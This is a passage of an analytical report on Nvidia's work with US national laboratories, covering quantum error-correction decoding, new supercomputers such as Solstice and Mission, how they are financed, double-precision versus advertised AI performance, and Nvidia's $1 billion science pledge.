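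The collaboration continued after the prize. Two of the Nvidia engineers, Joshua Romero and Sean Treichler, worked with Oak Ridge again on *Exascale Deep Learning for Scientific Inverse Problems* (2019), which used a neural network to work out the structure of materials from electron microscope data. Kurth moved from Berkeley to Nvidia. In 2022 Nvidia, Berkeley Lab and several universities published FourCastNet, an AI model that produces a week-long global weather forecast in under two seconds. FourCastNet supports the claim of continuous work because it came after DOE's last research contract with Nvidia under PathForward had ended.

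### Why a quantum computer needs a fast ordinary one

Most of the software work that Nvidia and the laboratories have recently announced is in quantum computing. An ordinary bit is either 0 or 1, while a quantum bit, or *qubit*, can be in a combination of the two. A group of qubits can be in a combination of all their possible values. Measuring the group gives only one of those values, with a probability that depends on the combination. A quantum program arranges its steps so that wrong answers tend to cancel out and right ones become likely. For a few kinds of problem, including some in chemistry and physics, this should take far fewer steps than any known method on an ordinary computer.

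Heat, stray fields and imperfect controls easily disturb qubits. NVIDIA's *Turn Down the Noise* says that qubits could do only hundreds of operations before the calculation broke down. Newer machines do better, but small error rates still add up over a long program. If each operation has a 1 in 1,000 chance of going wrong, a program with 7,500 operations finishes without an error about once in 1,800 attempts (0.999^7500 ≈ 0.00055).

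Error correction spreads the information in one *logical qubit* over many physical ones. The simplest version uses three qubits that should all have the same value. Measuring them directly would destroy the combination of 0 and 1 they encode, but the computer can check whether two neighbours have the same value without revealing either value.

| Do the first and second agree? | Do the second and third agree? | Likeliest error |
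|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | None |
| No | Yes | The first has flipped |
| No | No | The second has flipped |
| Yes | No | The third has flipped |

This fails only if at least two qubits flip. If each flips with 1% probability, the chance of that is 3 × 0.01² × 0.99 + 0.01³, or about 0.03%. Real codes must also handle a second type of error, which has no equivalent in ordinary bits, and errors in the checks themselves. They need tens to thousands of physical qubits for each logical qubit.

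An ordinary computer has to work out the most likely error from the checks, a task called *decoding*. A table of four rows is enough for two checks, but 100 checks have about 10^30 possible patterns of results, so the computer has to calculate the answer each time.

The decoder also has to work quickly. Many quantum processors produce a new round of checks about every microsecond, and at certain points the program can't continue until the decoder has caught up. If the decoder takes two microseconds per round, each wait is about twice as long as the last, because the qubits still need protection during the wait and more checks pile up. After 20 waits, the delay has grown about a millionfold. Even a decoder that is only slightly too slow therefore makes a long calculation impossible.

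### NVQLink and CUDA-Q

GPUs are good at decoding because they can examine many possible explanations at once, but messages normally take too long to travel between a GPU and the quantum processor. NVQLink, a design Nvidia announced in October 2025, specifies how the electronics that control the qubits exchange data with a GPU. Nvidia gives a round trip of under four microseconds. In an earlier demonstration that Nvidia described, the company SEEQC needed six microseconds for a five-qubit code, using an emulated quantum processor.

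When Nvidia announced NVQLink, it said that researchers at several laboratories had helped guide the design. It named seven DOE laboratories (Brookhaven, Fermilab, Berkeley, Los Alamos, Oak Ridge, Pacific Northwest and Sandia) and MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which works mainly for the Defense Department. Guiding a design could mean anything from writing specifications to attending a few meetings, so this is weaker evidence of joint development than the code and the paper from the climate study.

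NVQLink became publicly available in March 2026, according to NVIDIA's *Introducing cudaq-realtime for programming the Logical QPU* (2026). The most advanced use so far seems to be by a company, Quantinuum, rather than a laboratory. *Quantinuum Demonstrates Real-Time GPU Decoding During Quantum Computation* (Ur Rehman, 2026) reports that the company used NVQLink to correct errors during a calculation with logical qubits. Quantinuum's qubits are trapped ions, which work much more slowly than the superconducting circuits that IBM uses, so its decoder had more time.

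Decoders can also run on hardware other than GPUs. In October 2025, IBM said it could run its own decoder on AMD's reprogrammable chips about ten times faster than it needed. Nvidia has a commercial reason to make GPUs the standard choice before laboratories settle on something else.

CUDA-Q lets a programmer write one program that uses ordinary processors, GPUs and quantum processors together. On September 14, 2026, Nvidia added CUDA-Q Logical, which is for planning programs that will run on logical qubits. Wheatley (2026) explains in *Nvidia expands CUDA-Q platform to support fault-tolerant quantum processors* that this planning is difficult because the number of physical qubits a program needs depends on the error-correcting code, the algorithm and the hardware. With CUDA-Q Logical, researchers can simulate and compare different combinations before anyone builds the machine.

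Fermilab provided the most quoted result. Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia's new quantum layer cut Fermilab's design work*, reported that Anna Grassellino, Fermilab's chief technology officer, said a team had explored such combinations in three weeks, and that the same work would normally have taken about five months. That would be about seven times faster, but the five months are an estimate, and it came from a laboratory that works with Nvidia. To measure the saving, Fermilab would have to give the same task to comparable teams with and without the software. The estimate may well be right, since people who do such work have a fair idea of how long it takes, but it isn't a measurement like Oak Ridge's timings of S3D and LAMMPS.

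A second figure from the same launch has similar problems. Iceberg Quantum and Diraq, two quantum computing companies, estimated that 150,000 physical qubits would be enough for 1,000 logical ones. Nvidia said this was about a tenth of earlier estimates, but Stanciuc points out that it did not say whose estimates those were. The new estimate comes from a simulation, and none of the 1,000 logical qubits has been built.

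CUDA-Q is open source, so the laboratories can change and contribute to it. Stanciuc lists Fermilab and Sandia among eight organisations already using CUDA-Q Logical. Sandia has also created a benchmark, QUOPS, to compare quantum computers' progress towards being useful. QUOPS could be more valuable than another speedup from a supplier, provided the companies agree to be compared.

### The plans with IBM and Fermilab

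On November 16, 2026, Nvidia, IBM and Fermilab announced that they "intend to launch" a shared research platform (IBM, 2026). It would put Nvidia's DGX B200 computers next to IBM's quantum computers, including ones with the new Nighthawk processor, which has 120 qubits and can run programs with up to 7,500 two-qubit operations. Fermilab would contribute its physicists and its centre for superconducting quantum materials.

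Nvidia, IBM and Fermilab want to find out how several quantum processors could work together as one larger machine, and how much ordinary computing power it would need. The goal, according to Rojas (2026) in *NVIDIA, IBM and Fermilab pair GPUs with quantum chips for error fixes*, is to correct errors while the processor runs. Fermilab and IBM also plan to study which physics problems might justify the effort. One is lattice gauge theory, the type of calculation for which Jefferson Lab bought gaming cards in 2009. Ordinary computers are good at calculating some quantities in this field, such as particle masses, but are poor at simulating how quarks and gluons change over time, which a quantum computer might do more naturally.

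Of the projects announced since 2025, this one comes closest to joint development on paper, because each partner would bring something the others lack. Grassellino described it as a step towards a quantum computing facility that DOE would open to outside researchers. Whether it leads to one depends on funding and decisions largely outside the three partners' control.

In the same announcement, Nvidia presented a new decoding method that it said was up to 13,000 times faster, but it introduced this separately from the collaboration. *TCBP+JOBS* explains that the method estimates how likely each possible fault is, then uses these estimates to guide many searches at once on a GPU. The figure is a best case, so a typical gain will be smaller. Nvidia also offered it for research on error correction, where scientists simulate enormous numbers of errors to test a code, and a method can be excellent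 for that without answering within a few microseconds. On December 1, Nvidia announced another advance in error correction, using its Groq 3 LPX hardware, and said that it brought DOE's targets for quantum computing closer. This claim adds little evidence of joint work, because Nvidia can help DOE reach a target without working with a laboratory.

In a smaller project that is further along, IBM and Nvidia, with the French company Pasqal, helped connect quantum processors in November to Slurm, the program that schedules jobs on many of the world's supercomputers. According to IBM, Slurm previously treated a quantum processor as an add-on. Administrators can now reserve time on one and limit its use, as they do for GPUs. Slurm began at Livermore in the early 2000s as free software. In December 2025, Nvidia bought the company that maintains it, so the laboratories now partly depend on Nvidia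 for its upkeep.

### Argonne and Nemotron for Science

Nvidia also gives the laboratories AI models. Nemotron for Science, released on November 16, 2026, combines an open language model, Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, with instructions for training it further on a scientific subject. The release includes nearly 50,000 chemistry questions, such as whether a substance dissolves or how the human body processes it. A laboratory can download the model and run it on its own computers, which matters when the data are confidential.

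Nvidia names Argonne as a user of Nemotron. Argonne and the Jülich Supercomputing Centre in Germany are still building the model into AI agents for drug research and other scientific work. Neither Nvidia nor Argonne has published measurements showing what the agents can do with Nemotron that they couldn't do with another model. Argonne looks more like a user than a co-developer, but that would change if its scientists contributed data or training methods to later versions, as Berkeley's did with the code from the climate study.

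## Machines announced since 2025 and how they are paid for

Argonne is also the planned site of most of the machines Nvidia cites as its current work with the laboratories. In October 2025, Nvidia announced seven systems with its chips, five at Argonne and two at Los Alamos (NVIDIA, 2025). Berkeley Lab had announced an eighth, Doudna, in May. Most of the eight look like ordinary purchases. The clearest exception is Solstice, by far the largest, which private investors are supposed to pay for and companies are supposed to share. In July 2026, Argonne was apparently still looking for investors.

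### The eight machines

Nvidia's Blackwell GPUs came out in 2024. Their successor, Vera Rubin, combines a GPU called Rubin with a general-purpose processor called Vera.

| Machine | Purpose | Nvidia chips | Builder | Date first promised | Latest status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solstice, Argonne | AI for science, shared with companies | 100,000 Blackwell GPUs, later changed to Vera Rubin | Nvidia and Oracle | None | Financing apparently open in July 2026 |
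| Equinox, Argonne | AI for science | 10,000 Blackwell GPUs | Nvidia and Oracle | First half of 2026 | Under installation in May 2026 |
| Minerva, Argonne | Running trained AI models | Number unpublished | World Wide Technology and Nvidia | None | Announced October 2025 |
| Janus, Argonne | Training people in AI and supercomputing | Number unpublished | HPE and Nvidia | None | Announced October 2025 |
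| Tara, Argonne | Running AI models alongside large simulations | Number unpublished | Not named | None | Announced October 2025 |
| Mission, Los Alamos | Classified work for NNSA | 2,160 Rubin GPUs | HPE | Late 2027 | Due 2027 or 2028 |
| Vision, Los Alamos | Unclassified science and AI | About 1,300 Rubin GPUs | HPE | 2027 | Due 2027 or 2028 |
| Doudna, Berkeley | Open science of all kinds | Vera Rubin, number unpublished | Dell | 2026 | In March 2026, due late that year |

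Equinox has the earliest due date. Nvidia promised it for the first half of 2026, while the Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces New Partnership with NVIDIA and Oracle* gave only the year. In May 2026, Nvidia executive Ian Buck and Energy Secretary Chris Wright appeared together to discuss the Genesis Mission. Nvidia's write-up of the event, *Powering the Next American Century*, describes Equinox as "being stood up now", so at best the machine would be finished at the very end of the promised period.

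Solstice changed more, as Buck said at the same event that it would use Vera Rubin chips instead of Blackwell. The switch makes sense for a machine that has no chips installed yet, since a newer chip does more AI work for the same space and electricity. It also suggests that Solstice was never close to completion in its original form. ITPro's *US Department of Energy’s supercomputer shopping spree continues with Solstice and Equinox* noted that Nvidia and DOE initially gave no date for Solstice, so it has not missed an original deadline.

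NVIDIA had expected both Los Alamos machines, Mission and Vision, to be operational in 2027. In July 2026, NNSA (2026) expected full deployment of the two "in 2027 and 2028". NNSA may have meant 2027 for Mission and 2028 for Vision, which would make Vision a year late, or it may have meant that both will open in stages. Los Alamos has also added a third, smaller machine, Veritas, with 576 Rubin GPUs.

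The GPU counts for Los Alamos come from TechDefused's *Nvidia pushes agentic AI into supercomputing with Vera Rubin*. It lists 1,298 Rubin GPUs and 648 Vera processors for Vision. The other two machines have exactly two GPUs per processor, so Vision's true GPU count is probably 1,296. According to NVIDIA, Mission will also have 2,300 Vera processors without GPUs. These are presumably for programs that run badly on GPUs or that nobody has converted yet.

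Doudna will succeed Perlmutter and serve more than 11,000 researchers. Berkeley Lab's *DOE Announces New Supercomputer Powered by Dell and NVIDIA* (2025) promised it for 2026. In January 2026 the laboratory received Cech, a test system with 144 Blackwell GPUs, so that its staff and Dell could practise the installation and try out the software. As of March, Berkeley Lab (2026) still planned to deploy the full machine in late 2026, which would meet the original date but left almost no room for delay.

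### Who is to pay for Solstice

DOE's new model of shared machines began when Wright asked companies for an arrangement that would be "a win for you and a win for us", he told reporters (FedScoop, *Nvidia, Oracle to build Energy Department’s largest AI supercomputer*, 2025). He said DOE had 17 laboratories, plenty of land and very good scientists.

Under the deal, Oracle was to give DOE's researchers immediate access to Nvidia GPUs that it already had running, and Wright expected the first of this computing power within a week. The rest of the deal was much vaguer. NVIDIA (2025) said that Solstice would include "industry investments and use cases", and named Solstice, but not Equinox, as using the new model. Lockwood, a specialist writer on supercomputers, concluded that it was unclear who was paying for Solstice, where it would be installed and what research it was for.

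In July 2026, Argonne published a request for information about a "National Genesis Mission Supercomputing Center of Innovation" on its grounds. Smith (2026) reported in *Argonne Seeks Industry Input on National AI Supercomputing Center* that the center would have computing on the scale of 100,000 GPUs, supplied by Nvidia as an "anchor partner". The site, size and chip supplier all match Solstice, so the center is very likely the same project under a new name.

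Argonne issued a non-binding request for information, which laboratories use before a request for proposals when they don't yet know what they can get. It wanted to hear from organisations that could build, finance or run the centre, or reserve part of its capacity. It estimated that the first phase would need at least $6 billion of private money in 18 months. It also asked how to govern the centre and decide who may use it, according to Washington Technology's *Argonne National Laboratory seeks help, resources for AI supercomputing center* (2026). If the centre is Solstice, Argonne had a site and a chip supplier nine months after Nvidia announced the machine, but had not settled the terms for paying for it or using it.

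The sum is ten times the contract value of El Capitan and six times the value Nvidia puts on its whole October 2026 pledge. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and partners to build seven AI supercomputers for the U.S. gov't* describes Solstice as a 200-megawatt system. At $1 million per megawatt per year, the planning figure from the Titan era, electricity would add $200 million a year.

Investors would want this money back, and the obvious way to earn it is to rent out computing time. A rough calculation shows how much depends on the public share:

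1. If the centre costs $6 billion and lasts five years, it costs $1.2 billion a year, or $1.4 billion with electricity.
2. There are 8,760 hours in a year, so 100,000 GPUs provide 876 million GPU-hours.
3. Each GPU-hour therefore costs about $1.60.
4. If public researchers get a tenth of the time free, paying users have to cover the whole cost with the other nine-tenths, at about $1.78 an hour. If the researchers get half, the price rises to $3.20.

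The real cost would be higher, because this estimate leaves out interest, profit, staff and idle time, and because $6 billion is Argonne's minimum for the first phase. If the public gets more hours, either companies must pay more for theirs or DOE must pay for its own. If DOE pays, taxpayers would still finance part of the machine, but later and as rent. Argonne has said it wants to avoid taxpayer funds for most of the infrastructure, which does not rule out using them for some of it.

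### How this differs from buying a machine

Mission is a useful comparison because it is a conventional order for a similar generation of chips.

| | Solstice | Mission |
|---|---|---|
| Who pays for the machine | Mostly private investors, not yet named | NNSA |
| Who supplies the chips | Nvidia | Nvidia, through HPE |
| Who provides the site | Argonne | Los Alamos |
| Who pays for electricity | Unpublished | The laboratory, from federal funds |
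| Who owns the machine | Unpublished | The government, if it buys rather than leases |
| Who uses it | Public researchers and companies, in unpublished shares | Los Alamos and NNSA's weapons programme |
| Who answers to the laboratory for a delay | Unpublished | HPE |

NNSA has to pay for Mission entirely from its own budget, but it decides what runs on the machine until the day it is switched off. Solstice would give DOE access to a machine it could hardly afford, but DOE would depend on its partners' finances and on the contract's terms on priority. This raises questions that a laboratory rarely faces when it owns the computer, such as whether a company that has reserved half the GPUs can keep them during a public emergency, and what happens to the building if the investors pull out.

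Official descriptions make the two arrangements sound more alike than they are. NNSA calls Mission and Vision the result of a partnership and says it is "codesigning" them with HPE and Nvidia. Berkeley Lab calls Cech an example of a public-private partnership, although Dell is supplying it under the contract for Doudna. In both cases, a laboratory is getting a machine with Nvidia chips from a computer maker, much as Oak Ridge did with Summit.

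NNSA's claim of codesign has some basis. Los Alamos has worked with Nvidia on general-purpose processors for several years, and was to receive one of the first servers with the new Vera processor for testing in summer 2026. Galen Shipman, who designs the laboratory's most advanced systems, said the work had focused on unmet needs such as memory bandwidth and support for complex applications. If Los Alamos persuaded Nvidia to change the processor, that would be joint development as well as a sale. But NNSA doesn't say which features came from the laboratory, and Nvidia sells Vera on the open market.

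### Competition, access and public value

The shared model limits competition. In an ordinary purchase, the laboratory publishes its requirements and compares bids before choosing a supplier. Wright instead "reached out to the players in the industry", and Nvidia was already the anchor partner when Argonne asked for ideas in July 2026. Argonne said it was open to others, and companies can still compete to finance, build or operate the centre, but a rival chip maker has little chance of supplying most of the GPUs. Researchers who learn on 100,000 Nvidia GPUs will also write programs for them, which adds to the problem.

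DOE can reasonably answer that it made a deal with AMD at Oak Ridge a day before the one with Nvidia, so it still has two suppliers, even if they didn't bid against each other for the same machine. The AMD deal also supports DOE's main argument for the new model, which is that it delivers machines faster. Lux, the first of the two Oak Ridge machines, ranked 14th on the TOP500 in November 2026, about a year after it was announced (Roach, 2026, *AMD grabs over 40% of new TOP500 list for supercomputers*). Oak Ridge needed three years to get from the contract for Frontier to an exaflop, but the comparison favors Lux because Frontier was a much larger machine with chips that didn't exist when Oak Ridge ordered it. Solstice itself is so far poor evidence that the new model is faster.

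Access is the main concern of the universities. The Coalition for Academic Scientific Computation, which represents 112 research computing organisations, replied to Argonne's request in August. CASC (2026) warned that even an excellent centre would serve the country badly if the way in was "slow, opaque, or reachable only by institutions with the staff and budget" to manage it. It asked for:

- affordable access for academic researchers and students, including those at smaller universities
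- a right for groups of small institutions to reserve computing time together
- training and internships as part of any deal for private use
- a say for university computing staff in writing the terms

CASC has an interest in the outcome because its members run the regional centres that it wants Argonne to work through, but its concern is fair. The science laboratories normally award free computing time for open research. A centre that has to repay $6 billion has a reason to prefer paying customers, and a small college can't outbid a drug company. Argonne did ask for advice on this point, which is a good sign, but it had not published access rules by the time CASC replied.

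The public value is harder to judge. Supporters can say that DOE gets something for very little money, since it already had the land and the companies take the financial risk. Argonne also says the centre would be the world's largest AI computing resource dedicated to science, engineering and medicine. How far that is true depends on how much of the centre the companies use, and for what. A company's search for new battery materials would probably count as science even if it kept the results private, but training a commercial chatbot would not. The public benefit also depends on how much of the laboratories' own science these GPUs can do well.

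### What 2,200 exaflops means

Nvidia said Solstice and Equinox would together provide 2,200 exaflops of "AI performance". That is more than 1,600 times Frontier's Linpack score. HotHardware's *NVIDIA And Oracle Collaborate On Beastly 100K Blackwell GPU AI Supercomputer* cautioned that the number "deserves a little decoding".

Dividing 2,200 exaflops by 110,000 GPUs gives 20 petaflops per GPU. Nvidia's data sheets list that speed for a Blackwell GPU only when it uses 4-bit numbers and a feature called sparsity.

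A 4-bit number can take only 16 forms. In Nvidia's format they are 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, each with a plus or minus sign. Every group of 16 numbers shares a scale factor, so a group can represent large or tiny values, but the numbers within it can still differ only by these few steps. This precision is often enough to run a trained neural network and, with care, to train one.

Sparsity doubles the figure. If half of the numbers in each small group are zero, the chip can skip multiplying them, and Nvidia counts the skipped operations as if the chip had done them. A network gets no benefit unless its developers have arranged its zeros in this pattern.

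Berkeley Lab rates Cech's 144 Blackwell GPUs at 1.44 exaflops in 4-bit arithmetic, or 10 petaflops each. That is half the per-GPU figure implied by Nvidia's total for Solstice and Equinox. By Berkeley's method, those two machines would total 1,100 exaflops.

Berkeley also gives Cech's speed in double precision, which is 5.76 petaflops, or 40 trillion operations per second for each GPU. If Argonne's machines used the same version of the chip, their total would be

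110,000 × 40 × 10^12 = 4.4 × 10^18 operations per second, or 4.4 exaflops.

The advertised number is 500 times larger than the double-precision figure of 4.4 exaflops, and even 4.4 may be too high, because Blackwell comes in two main versions for data centres. The later version, the B300, also reaches 20 petaflops in 4-bit arithmetic with sparsity, but does only about 1.2 trillion double-precision operations per second. A machine with 110,000 B300s would total 0.13 exaflops in double precision, less than Summit had in 2018. The announcement said only "Blackwell", so it is unclear whether the machine would be faster than El Capitan in double precision or slower than Summit.

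The switch to Vera Rubin changed the numbers again. Buck said that Solstice alone would now provide 5,000 exaflops, or 50 petaflops for each GPU. Nvidia's data sheet gives that speed for running trained models in 4-bit arithmetic, and 33 trillion operations per second for double precision. (TechDefused's rounded figure of 5 petaflops for a rack of 144 GPUs comes to about 35 trillion each.)

| Machine | Advertised AI speed, exaflops | Double precision, exaflops |
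|---|---|---|
| Equinox, with B200 GPUs | 200 | 0.4 |
| Solstice as announced, with B200 GPUs | 2,000 | 4.0 |
| Solstice with Rubin GPUs | 5,000 | 3.3 |

Solstice's advertised speed rose by a factor of 2.5, while its double-precision speed fell by about a sixth if the original plan was for the B200. At 3.3 exaflops, it would still have a higher peak than El Capitan, which has about 2.8. But El Capitan runs Linpack on about 29 megawatts, so it would provide roughly six times as much double-precision speed per megawatt as a 200-megawatt Solstice. That makes Solstice a poor design for a machine meant mainly for conventional simulation.

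### Do AI chips suit physical simulation?

Scientists disagree about how much this matters. DOE warned in 2024 that companies' plans could disrupt its scientific programs. The speeds below, from Nvidia's data sheets, show why. They are in trillions of double-precision operations per second.

| GPU | Year | General arithmetic | Multiplying matrices | Memory bandwidth, terabytes per second | Operations per number read |
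|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| K20X (Titan) | 2012 | 1.3 | 1.3 | 0.25 | 42 |
| V100 (Summit, Sierra) | 2017 | 7.8 | 7.8 | 0.9 | 69 |
| A100 (Perlmutter) | 2020 | 9.7 | 19.5 | 1.6 | 50 |
| H100 | 2022 | 34 | 67 | 3.35 | 81 |
| B200 (Cech) | 2024 | 40 | 40 | 8 | 40 |
| B300 | 2025 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 8 | 1.2 |
| Rubin (Mission, Vision, Doudna) | 2026 | 33 | 200, by emulation | 22 | 12 |

Until 2022, each generation of Nvidia GPUs was faster in double precision than the one before. Since then, double-precision speed for general arithmetic has stayed about the same, except on the B300, where Nvidia removed most of the double-precision circuits to make room for low-precision ones.

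The last two columns support the opposite view, because faster memory helps many simulations more than faster arithmetic does. A double-precision number takes eight bytes, so Rubin's memory can deliver 2.75 trillion numbers per second. The chip can do about 12 operations in the time it takes to read one number. A program that needs fewer than 12 operations per number read is limited by the memory, and extra arithmetic circuits would sit idle.

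The quark calculations at Jefferson Lab are a good example. In double precision, each point on the grid takes 1,320 operations and 2,880 bytes, or 360 numbers, which is about 3.7 operations per number. The V100's memory limits this calculation to about 0.4 trillion operations per second and Rubin's to about 10 trillion. Rubin would therefore run it some 24 times faster, even though its peak speed in double precision is only about four times higher. On a B300 the memory would allow 3.7 trillion, but the chip can do only 1.2 trillion, so here the missing circuits really would slow the program down. (QUDA's 16-bit method avoids most of the problem.)

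The laboratory staff who chose Nvidia's chips tend to make similar arguments. Shipman put memory bandwidth first among the needs that Los Alamos had worked on. Berkeley's Sudip Dosanjh said that one cabinet of Blackwell hardware has twice the double-precision speed of Edison, which filled the whole floor and was the laboratory's flagship machine until 2019. Edison is easy to beat, however. Shipman and Dosanjh also aren't neutral, because they have committed their laboratories to these machines, but they do know what their users run.

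#### Emulating double precision

Programs that multiply large matrices do many operations for each number they read, so they could use all of a chip's arithmetic circuits. Calculations of the electronic structure of materials often work this way, and so does Linpack. For these programs, Nvidia builds double-precision results out of low-precision arithmetic, using a method named after the Japanese mathematician Katsuhisa Ozaki.

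The idea is the one behind long multiplication. Someone who can multiply only two-digit numbers can still work out 1,234 × 5,678 by splitting each number in two:

- 12 × 56 = 672, which counts ten thousands
- 12 × 78 + 34 × 56 = 2,840, which counts hundreds
- 34 × 78 = 2,652, which counts ones

Adding 6,720,000, 284,000 and 2,652 gives 7,006,652, the exact answer. The Ozaki method does the same with entire matrices. It splits every number into slices of about eight bits, multiplies the slices on the chip's tensor cores without rounding, and adds up the results with the right weights.

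A double-precision number has 53 significant bits, so it needs seven slices. That makes 49 pairs of slices to multiply, but 21 affect only digits too small to keep, which leaves 28. The method therefore saves time when the chip is more than 28 times faster with 8-bit numbers than in double precision. The B200 is about 125 times faster with 8-bit numbers, at roughly 5,000 trillion operations per second. Dividing by 28 gives about 180 trillion double-precision operations per second, compared with 40 trillion for the double-precision circuits. The actual gain is smaller because splitting and recombining the matrices takes time.

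In 2025 Ozaki and two colleagues in Japan tested a newer version that needs fewer multiplications. On Nvidia's GH200, the chip in Venado, it multiplied large matrices 1.4 times as fast as the double-precision circuits and did 43% more work for the same energy. The test was independent of Nvidia's marketing, but Ozaki invented the method. It was a fairly demanding test because the GH200 has strong double-precision hardware, and the gain should be larger on a chip where that hardware is weaker.

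Accuracy depends on the data because all the numbers in a row of the matrix share one scale, set by the largest. Seven slices cover about 17 decimal digits below that, so a number ten billion times smaller than the largest keeps only about seven digits. Nvidia's software checks for this and adds slices, or switches back to the double-precision circuits if it would need too many. Ten slices take 55 multiplications, compared with 28 for seven, so using ten roughly halves the speed.

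AMD, which still builds more double-precision hardware into its chips than Nvidia does, has argued that emulation does well in benchmarks but is not yet proven in real simulations. AMD has an obvious commercial motive, but it is right that the method covers only matrix multiplication. Emulation doesn't help programs that do a lot of other double-precision arithmetic. A simulation of burning fuel, for instance, calculates the rates of many chemical reactions in every cell. It does dozens of operations for each number it reads, so faster memory doesn't help much either, and Rubin would be no better at it than the H100 from 2022.

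NNSA is buying Mission for weapons work, where double precision matters most. Its 2,160 Rubin GPUs would do about 71 petaflops in general double-precision arithmetic, well below Sierra's peak of 125.71 petaflops. Mission would have an eighth as many GPUs as Sierra, but they could read about 48 petabytes per second from memory, three times as much as Sierra's. Los Alamos evidently expects memory speed to limit its programs more often than arithmetic speed, and NNSA has El Capitan at Livermore for programs that need more arithmetic.

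## What the $1 billion pledge promises, and to whom

Nvidia promised five years of support that it values at $1 billion, for universities, quantum computing and certain cloud companies. The national laboratories can benefit too, mostly through the Genesis Mission, but no published term guarantees them a share. If much of the support turns out to be computing time, it will cost Nvidia far less than $1 billion.

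### The terms

dpa-AFX's *NVIDIA Commits $1 Bln To Advance U.S. Science Over Five Years* (2026) reports that Nvidia announced "commitments valued at $1 billion". That would be $200 million a year if split evenly over the five years. Nvidia does not say how it will divide the total among the three uses, as Constantin points out, so universities can't tell whether to expect most of it or very little.

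An article by 杨 in the Chinese financial press, *英伟达拟5年投入10亿美元，推动美国“超级智能”科研，布局量子计算、医疗和能源安全*, gives a fuller account of the uses. Universities are to receive access to computing and AI infrastructure. All three uses are still described so loosely that they could cover very different transactions.

| Use | What Nvidia might provide | What Nvidia might get back |
|---|---|---|
| University research | Free or cheaper computing time, hardware, software | Researchers who know its products |
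| US quantum computing | Research money, hardware, or cash for shares in quantum companies | The shares, and users for CUDA-Q and NVQLink |
| Cloud providers that serve government | Cheaper chips, loans, cash for shares, or advance orders for computing time | Chip sales, interest, shares |

Only the first column comes from Nvidia, and the other two list possibilities. It matters whether Nvidia gives or invests the money, because an investor expects a return. Huang called the $1 billion an "investment", a word companies often use for gifts too. But Nvidia does buy stakes in quantum companies, and in September 2025 its venture arm invested in Quantinuum, PsiQuantum and QuEra. If Nvidia counts such purchases towards the pledge, part of the $1 billion could earn it a profit.

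### How the laboratories could benefit

Lilly describes the pledge as embedding Nvidia's hardware and software across the top national laboratories. That goes well beyond the three uses. Lilly may be combining the pledge with the Argonne and Los Alamos machines, which Nvidia mentioned in the same announcement but had made public a year earlier. There are still several ways for the support to reach a laboratory:

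- **The consortium.** All 17 national laboratories belong to the Genesis Mission Consortium, according to the U.S. Department of Energy (2026), along with five NNSA plants and sites. Anything Nvidia gives to the consortium could therefore go to a laboratory.
- **Genesis Mission projects.** Laboratories lead 87 of the first 278 projects, as the U.S. Department of Energy's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) shows. The winning teams get AI models and software from industry partners through the programme's computing platform.
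- **University teams.** Universities lead another 168 of those projects. A university with free Nvidia computing time could use it for work with a laboratory's scientists.
- **Cloud providers.** Laboratories rent cloud computing as well as owning machines, so cheaper chips for a provider could mean lower prices for them.
- **Nvidia's memorandum with DOE.** Its plans include open AI models for science and AI "co-scientists" that help write code, according to NVIDIA. Nvidia could count its work on these towards the pledge.

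The pledge seems most likely to reach the laboratories through the consortium and the projects, because the laboratories already take part in them. But Nvidia could keep every term of the pledge without giving the laboratories anything.

### Does the White House describe the same pledge?

On the day of Nvidia's announcement, the White House counted the company's $1 billion as part of $2.4 billion in AI tools and compute credits (vouchers for computing time) for the consortium. Wilkinson reports that the White House named 11 partners. *Trump to unveil $2.4B in AI credits to boost federal research* (Constantin, 2026) attributes the whole $2.4 billion to the five largest, but the shares it lists add up to only $2 billion. The other six partners presumably promised the remaining $400 million.

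| Donor | Pledge in October 2026 | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | $1 billion | 42% |
| AMD | $500 million | 21% |
| OpenAI | $200 million | 8% |
| Anthropic | $150 million | 6% |
| Google | $150 million | 6% |
| Six others | About $400 million | 17% |

The two descriptions of Nvidia's share only partly match. Computing access for universities could easily take the form of credits, and the consortium has been open to universities since July. Support for cloud providers might also work this way, if Nvidia paid them to run scientists' jobs. An investment in quantum computing is harder to count as an AI tool or a compute credit. The White House may have described the whole $1 billion as AI tools and compute credits when only some of it is, in which case the consortium will get less than the $2.4 billion.

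#### The $800 million from July

The U.S. Department of Energy had already announced on July 22 that consortium members had committed more than $800 million. The commitments included credits, access to AI models, cloud infrastructure, scientific expertise and direct funding. The department gave no breakdown by company, so it is unclear whether Nvidia had promised any of it.

A later total suggests that the two announcements overlap. By late November industry partners had committed $2.5 billion altogether, according to Wilkinson (2026), in *1 year into Genesis Mission, Energy official emphasizes need for more funding*. If none of the July commitments had been in the October total, the sum would have been at least

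$0.8 billion + $2.4 billion = $3.2 billion.

That is $700 million more than the November figure, so the October total probably includes most of what DOE announced in July. But the July sum also covered non-profit and philanthropic members, whose money may not count as coming from industry. Google also promised $40 million in cloud credits and AI tokens (units of text that a model reads or writes) in July, according to AIP's *The Week of July 27, 2026* (2026). Its October share was $150 million, which may or may not include the $40 million.

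At least about $200 million of Nvidia's $1 billion must be new. That is how much would be new if Nvidia had provided all $800 million from July, which is very unlikely because the consortium includes 41 companies, non-profits and philanthropies.

### How to price a gift of computing

Anyone who puts a value on a gift in kind has at least three prices to choose from:

1. The **list price** is what the seller advertises. For computing time, it is the hourly rate that a customer without a contract would pay.
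2. The **fair market value** is what a willing buyer and seller would agree on. Large customers negotiate discounts, so for a big block of computing time this is usually well below the list price.
3. The **cost** is what the donor spends to provide the gift.

Chips have an unusually wide gap between price and production cost. Nvidia keeps roughly 70% of its revenue after production costs, so hardware it sells for $40,000 costs about $12,000 to make.

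The rules for valuing donated equipment depend on how the value will be used. A university that counts the equipment towards its share of a federal project can't value it above fair market value, which here would be about $40,000. Companies that give universities research equipment they made themselves can take a special US tax deduction, capped at twice the cost, or $24,000. Neither rule applies to a press release, in which a company can announce the list price as long as it doesn't mislead its investors. Nvidia has not explained how it reached $1 billion.

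#### What $200 million a year would buy

Suppose Nvidia gives one year's share of the pledge entirely as computing time. The number of GPU-hours depends on the price. The following assumptions are rough, but they show how wide the range is:

- The list price is $5 per GPU-hour for a recent chip, and a large customer pays half of that.
- Each GPU, with its share of the building and the rest of the machine, costs a buyer $60,000. This matches Argonne's estimate of $6 billion for a centre on the scale of 100,000 GPUs.
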